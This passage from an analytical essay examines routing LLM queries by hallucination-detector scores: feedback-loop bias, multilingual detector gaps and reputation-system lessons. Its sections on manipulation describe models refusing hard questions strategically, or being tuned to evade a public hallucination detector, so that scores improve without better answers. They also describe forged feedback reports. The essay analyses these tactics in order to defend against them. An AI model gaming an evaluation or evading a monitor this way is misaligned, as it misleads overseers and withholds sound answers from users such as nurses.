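No published experiment appears to have routed live traffic by hallucination scores and checked whether the scores became less accurate. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) warn in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that a router's past decisions can become its training data. They add that none of the systems they review deals with this problem, because all train on fixed offline data.

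The closest test is *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by Amazon researchers and academic colleagues. The researchers recorded how seven open-weight models answered about 48,000 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging each answer correct or incorrect. The judge agreed with the majority of six human experts on 92 percent of 150 sampled answers. The simulation had results for every model, but each router received only those of the models it chose. Each router started with random choices, then went through five rounds of training on the results so far and choosing models for the next batch.

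The researchers measured success on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct answers from fast models. Two ordinary routers hardly improved over the five rounds, despite having more data each time. BaRP, the router by Wei, Yang and colleagues that learns from partial feedback, improved from 0.294 to 0.320. Li and colleagues conclude that the ordinary routers were reinforcing their own blind spots and that the variety of data matters more than the amount. This supports the case for exploration, but BaRP also learns in a different way, so exploration may not explain the whole difference.

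In the same experiment, selective observation lowered the routers' scores even without a feedback loop. The two ordinary routers scored 0.40 and 0.43 when they trained on every model's results, but both scored about 0.22 when they trained on the result of one randomly chosen model per question. With this partial data, they answered more questions correctly but relied too much on large, slow models, because the data didn't include whether a faster model would also have been right. In a further test, routers trained on logs from three other ways of choosing models. No router did better than the method that had produced its log, which suggests that a poor initial policy can have lasting effects.

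Unlike reputation routers, the routers in the simulation learned from correctness and speed instead of hallucination verdicts, and they predicted results for individual questions instead of averaging them by domain. The models never changed, so no score could go out of date. The simulation also found only that the ordinary routers failed to improve, not that they got worse. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* has a similar limitation because it replays data from static benchmarks, which may not capture how users change their behaviour.

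An operator could test for the loop by assigning a small share of questions at random, routing the rest by score, and keeping the two sets of verdicts apart. If model A looks worse than model B in the main record but better in the random one, and the difference is too large to be luck, routing has distorted the comparison. To detect a true difference between hallucination rates of 4 and 6 percent with the usual statistical power, the random record needs about 1,900 verdicts per model. A shared router that received 1,200 medical questions a day and assigned 5 percent of them at random between two models would have enough after about two months. A single hospital with 30 questions a day would need nearly seven years, so it would have to use an offline test instead.

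## Who can manipulate the scores, and who bears the errors?

Assigning some questions at random can show whether routing has distorted a comparison between models, but it gives much less protection against people who distort the comparison deliberately. Once a score decides which model gets a hospital's medical questions, and therefore which company is paid for answering them, companies have a reason to raise their scores without improving their answers.

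### Better scores without better answers

Refusals lower a model's hallucination score because they contain almost nothing for HaluGate to flag. Counting only attempted answers corrects for this if the model refuses at random, but not if it refuses the questions it would probably have got wrong.

Suppose model B receives 1,000 medical questions, 200 of them hard, and the detector makes no mistakes. B hallucinates on 2 percent of the easy questions and 20 percent of the hard ones. Its maker then trains it to decline 150 of the hard ones. Model A answers everything and hallucinates on 4 percent.

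| | Answer rate | Hallucinated answers | Hallucination rate among answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B before | 100% | 56 | 5.6% | 944 |
| Model B after | 85% | 26 | 3.1% | 824 |
| Model A | 100% | 40 | 4.0% | 960 |

B overtakes A although its medical knowledge has not improved. Reporting the answer rate beside the hallucination rate exposes this, because nurses get 136 fewer sound answers from B than from A. Splitting the answer rate by difficulty makes it clearer, since B answers every easy question but only a quarter of the hard ones.

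Refusing isn't always gaming, though. By refusing 150 questions, B avoided 30 hallucinations but also withheld 120 sound answers. That is worthwhile if a hallucination does more than five times as much harm as a missing answer, which is plausible for drug doses because the nurse can check the handbook. The hospital could set a minimum answer rate for each domain, or pass the declined questions to A. But A would then receive B's hardest questions, and A's score would get worse.

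Hedging is harder to count because a reply like "The dose depends on the patient, so check the handbook" looks like an answer but contains no dose. A judge model or a person would have to decide whether each reply contains what the nurse asked for. Detectors may also have been trained on few refusals. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built a large training set for detectors and removed the refusals because unsupported passages in them are difficult to mark.

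A provider could also tune its model to the detector. LettuceDetect, on which HaluGate's classifier is modelled, has public code and trained models. A provider could generate several answers to each question, keep those that the public detector passes, and train on them. The model's measured hallucination rate would fall, partly because it made fewer errors and partly because the detector missed more of them. An operator can check a sample with a second, private detector. If a model's rate halves on the public detector but barely changes on the private one, the operator should have answers labelled by hand before sending the model more traffic.

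These tactics are inferences from how the score works, not reports of what providers have done.

### False reports

Some routers accept reports from users or other software about whether an answer was good. A competitor could use these to report a model's sound answers as hallucinations. Suppose model A has 40 hallucination flags in 1,000 verdicts and model B has 60 in 1,000. If one account adds 100 false reports against A, A's score rises from 4 to 12.7 percent and the router sends the traffic to B. If the router limits each account to the weight of ten verdicts, A's score rises only to 50/1,010, or about 5 percent, which is still better than B's 6 percent.

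The limit works only if the router knows who is reporting, since someone with ten accounts can again add 100 reports. A filter that discards reports disagreeing with the majority doesn't solve this, because it throws out the honest reports when one party controls most of the accounts. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) points out this flaw in one such filter, by Whitby and colleagues.

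The router therefore has to be selective about its sources of outcome data. vLLM's *security* (2026), a July plan for hardening the router, calls for authenticated feedback and for a caller identity that is never taken from prompt text. It also calls for an explanation of how each feature that learns from outcomes handles deliberately false data and how operators can correct it. In its plan for learning from tool use, vLLM would accept results only from a trusted gateway, so that nobody could forge one inside an ordinary request. All of these are requirements for future work.

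HaluGate's verdicts are harder to fake than user reports because the operator runs the detector. But if one customer sends half of a shared router's medical questions, half of the router's medical verdicts will be based on that customer's traffic. A limit per account therefore makes sense for detector verdicts too.

### Lessons from online markets

The router's scoring formula is much older than language models. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed it for online traders.

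They also give less weight to reports from people with poor reputations. Suppose a reporter has r good marks and s bad ones, and submits n new reports that all agree. By their formula, these count as:

2rn / ((s + 2)(n + 2) + 2r)

| Reporter's record | Ten new reports count as |
|---|---|
| 18 good, 0 bad | 6 |
| 9 good, 9 bad | 1.2 |
| No record | 0 |

A router should base these marks on whether a person's earlier reports held up when checked by hand, since a reliable customer or seller isn't necessarily an honest reviewer. Creating many new accounts would then have no effect on the scores, but honest newcomers would also have no influence until someone had checked their reports.

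Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions, so that a trader can't build a reputation on trivial sales. A hospital could likewise give verdicts on drug doses more weight than verdicts on less dangerous questions. As a warning, they cite three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. A model provider could similarly earn a good score with a strong model and then serve a cheaper one under the same name.

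Anyone who can easily change names can shed a bad reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) modelled strangers who meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can take a new identity for free. A newcomer might be a known cheat with a new name, so established players treat newcomers badly until they have earned better treatment. This is wasteful because most newcomers may be honest, but Friedman and Resnick proved that when players make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than this one.

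Model A's maker could lower its score in the hospital's router from 11.4 percent to 5 percent by releasing the same model under a new name, because the prior Beta(1, 19) gives a new model a score of 5 percent. Sporas, an older system described in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), starts every newcomer at the minimum reputation, so changing names doesn't improve a reputation. But if the router adopted this rule and always picked the model with the best score, it would never try a new model.

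Friedman and Resnick discuss two remedies: an entry fee, and an identifier that each person can get only once. Testing a model offline before it receives live traffic works like an entry fee and also measures the model. Starting each new model with its maker's past record would work like the identifier. That seems unfair to a company whose new model is better than its earlier ones, so the test is the better remedy.

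The parallel with markets is limited because Friedman and Resnick were interested in reputation as a motive for good behaviour, not as a signal of skill. A trader can start being honest as soon as they decide to, but a company needs time to make its model more knowledgeable.

### Catching a dishonest host

*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses reputation for a different purpose. It is a design for a network in which organisations lend one another servers to run language models. Each host promises to run a particular model but could save money by secretly running a smaller one.

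A committee of verifiers sends test prompts through an anonymous network, so the host can't distinguish them from users' questions. Each verifier has its own copy of the promised model and calculates the probability that this copy assigns to each token of the host's reply. The reply's score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. After each round of tests, the committee updates the host's reputation:

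new reputation = 0.4 × old reputation + 0.6 × average score in this round

If a host with a reputation of 0.6 switches to a model whose replies average 0.2, its reputation drops to 0.36, below the 0.4 cut-off for trusted hosts. Repeated low scores bring an extra penalty. More than two thirds of the committee must agree on each update.

In a prototype, hosts promised to run a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but the dishonest ones ran Llama models with 1 or 3 billion. With 50 prompts per round, the scores of honest and dishonest hosts were clearly separated after the first round. Under the strictest penalty, most dishonest hosts' scores fell below 0.1 within five rounds.

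This test shows which model a host is running, not whether its answers are true. If the genuine model tends to invent a dose, the verifier's copy will also assign that dose a high probability, and the host will get a good score. A better model could get a bad score for wording its answers differently. Ranking genuine models by accuracy is harder because there is no equivalent reference for the truth. The method also requires a copy of the model, which an operator can't get for a closed commercial one. Hidden test prompts would still be useful in a hallucination test, since a provider couldn't make its model more careful only during tests.

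### Users with thin or unreliable scores

Errors in the scores don't affect everyone equally. A router that tracks reliability only by model and domain ignores language, so it sends requests from speakers of a minority language to whichever model works best for the majority.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five open models questions about Wikipedia articles and trained a detector for each language. These are the shares of answers that the detectors flagged for four of the models:

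| | English | German | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 19% |

Suppose a router must choose between Qwen3-14B and Cogito 70B, and 95 percent of its users write in German and 5 percent in Icelandic. Across both languages, 5.1 percent of Qwen's answers are flagged, compared with 6.7 percent of Cogito's, so the router sends everyone to Qwen. But in Icelandic the rates are 26 percent for Qwen and 19 percent for Cogito, so Icelandic speakers receive 70 more flagged answers per 1,000 than they would from Cogito. Separate scores for each language would reveal this, but slowly. If the router checks 30 answers a day from each model, only one or two will be in Icelandic, and it will need about a year to detect the difference with the usual statistical power.

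The number of extra hallucinations is inferred from the measured flag rates. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detectors may raise more false alarms in less-served languages, which would exaggerate the gap between English and Icelandic.

Other tests also show that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on language. Rykov and colleagues measured the overlap between the passages a detector flagged and those that were hallucinated. A version of LettuceDetect trained on English data scored 43 percent in English and 17 percent in Hindi, though it did better in Finnish than in English. A detector trained on 14 languages scored 71 percent in English and 61 percent in Hindi. On one benchmark, *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a detector that uses a model's internal activity, scored about 98 percent in English, 96 percent in French and, depending on the model, 76 to 79 percent in Amharic.

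A general-purpose judge can cause the opposite problem. In KR Labs' *LettuceDetect Goes Multilingual*, GPT-4.1-mini caught about 95 percent of hallucinations in six widely spoken languages, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Detectors trained for each language were much more balanced, and the larger versions had F1 scores of 73 to 77 percent.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. When four models had to name the capitals of places, their accuracy was 64 percent lower in Bengali than in English and 66 percent lower in Urdu. One detector's ability to rank hallucinated answers above correct ones fell by only 6 percent in Bengali and 11 percent in Urdu. The contrast was smaller on science questions in Bengali,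 where the models' accuracy fell by 31 percent and the detector's ability by 18 percent.

Those detectors had been trained in the language they were checking. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English, its performance on the capitals fell by 30 percent in Bengali and 35 percent in Urdu, where it was barely better than guessing. The detector therefore needs training and testing in every language the router serves. HaluGate's published accuracy figures aren't broken down by language, so a hospital with many Urdu-speaking patients would have to run that test itself.

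The same applies to subjects that are unlike a detector's training data. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) inserted small errors, such as a method that doesn't exist, into correct answers about code. An older LettuceDetect model had an F1 score of 0.17 for finding them, and a new one trained partly on code reached 0.60. The new model has 2 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as HaluGate's classifier, so better coverage may come with slower checks. A specialised department can easily have both few verdicts and a detector that wasn't trained for its documents.

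### One model's mistakes and everyone's answers

Researchers have measured routers sending nearly all questions of one kind to a single model, but the harm from this is mostly inferred. Suppose model B always gives the same wrong dose for one drug. If five models share the medical questions equally, about a fifth of the nurses who ask about that drug will see the mistake, but all of them will if B gets every question. Nurses who compare answers would then find that they agree, so they would lose a common way of noticing an error.

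If B hallucinates less than the other four models, concentrating traffic on B still produces fewer total errors than an even split, and correcting one of B's mistakes helps everyone at once. However, many users may receive the same rare error, and an average error rate doesn't distinguish ten unrelated mistakes from the same wrong dose given ten times. Sending a few high-risk questions to two unrelated models and comparing their answers would catch some of these shared errors.

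A pooled score can also spread one organisation's mistake to others. The vLLM project lists shared reputation as a research topic and calls for explicit limits on who trusts whose data. Without such limits, one operator's badly configured detector could divert traffic away from a good model at forty hospitals.

The people affected would have trouble objecting. A provider may notice that its traffic has fallen without knowing that a score caused it, and a nurse may not know which model answered. The reasons vLLM plans to log would help an operator investigate a complaint, but logging them wouldn't give the provider or the nurse a right to see the score or have it reviewed.

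A workable appeal against a reliability score would require the number of verdicts, the answer rate, the detector's version and a sample of the flagged answers. The sample is needed because most flags on a reliable model can be false alarms. Showing it to the provider could expose patient data, and a detailed list of flags would make it easier to tune a model to the detector. An independent reviewer who sees the answers and reports only the corrected rate would avoid most of these problems.

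### Would these users be better off without scores?

Routing without hallucination scores also treats users unequally. An operator who routes by price may choose the smallest model that seems adequate, which usually means adequate for most users. In Thoresen and Smart's test, replacing Cogito 32B with Qwen3-0.6B would add 6 flagged answers per 100 in English and 42 per 100 in Icelandic. Routing by habit has a similar bias if the operator chose the usual model after trying it in English.

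A difference that large can show up even in a score based on few verdicts. By the earlier approximation, distinguishing 60 from 18 percent takes about 20 verdicts per model, or two weeks if each model gives one or two Icelandic answers a day. Distinguishing Cogito 32B from Cogito 70B, at 18 and 19 percent, would take more than 20,000 verdicts per model. For small groups of users, live scores are therefore much better for ruling out a very bad model than for choosing between two decent ones, provided that someone has checked the detector in their language.
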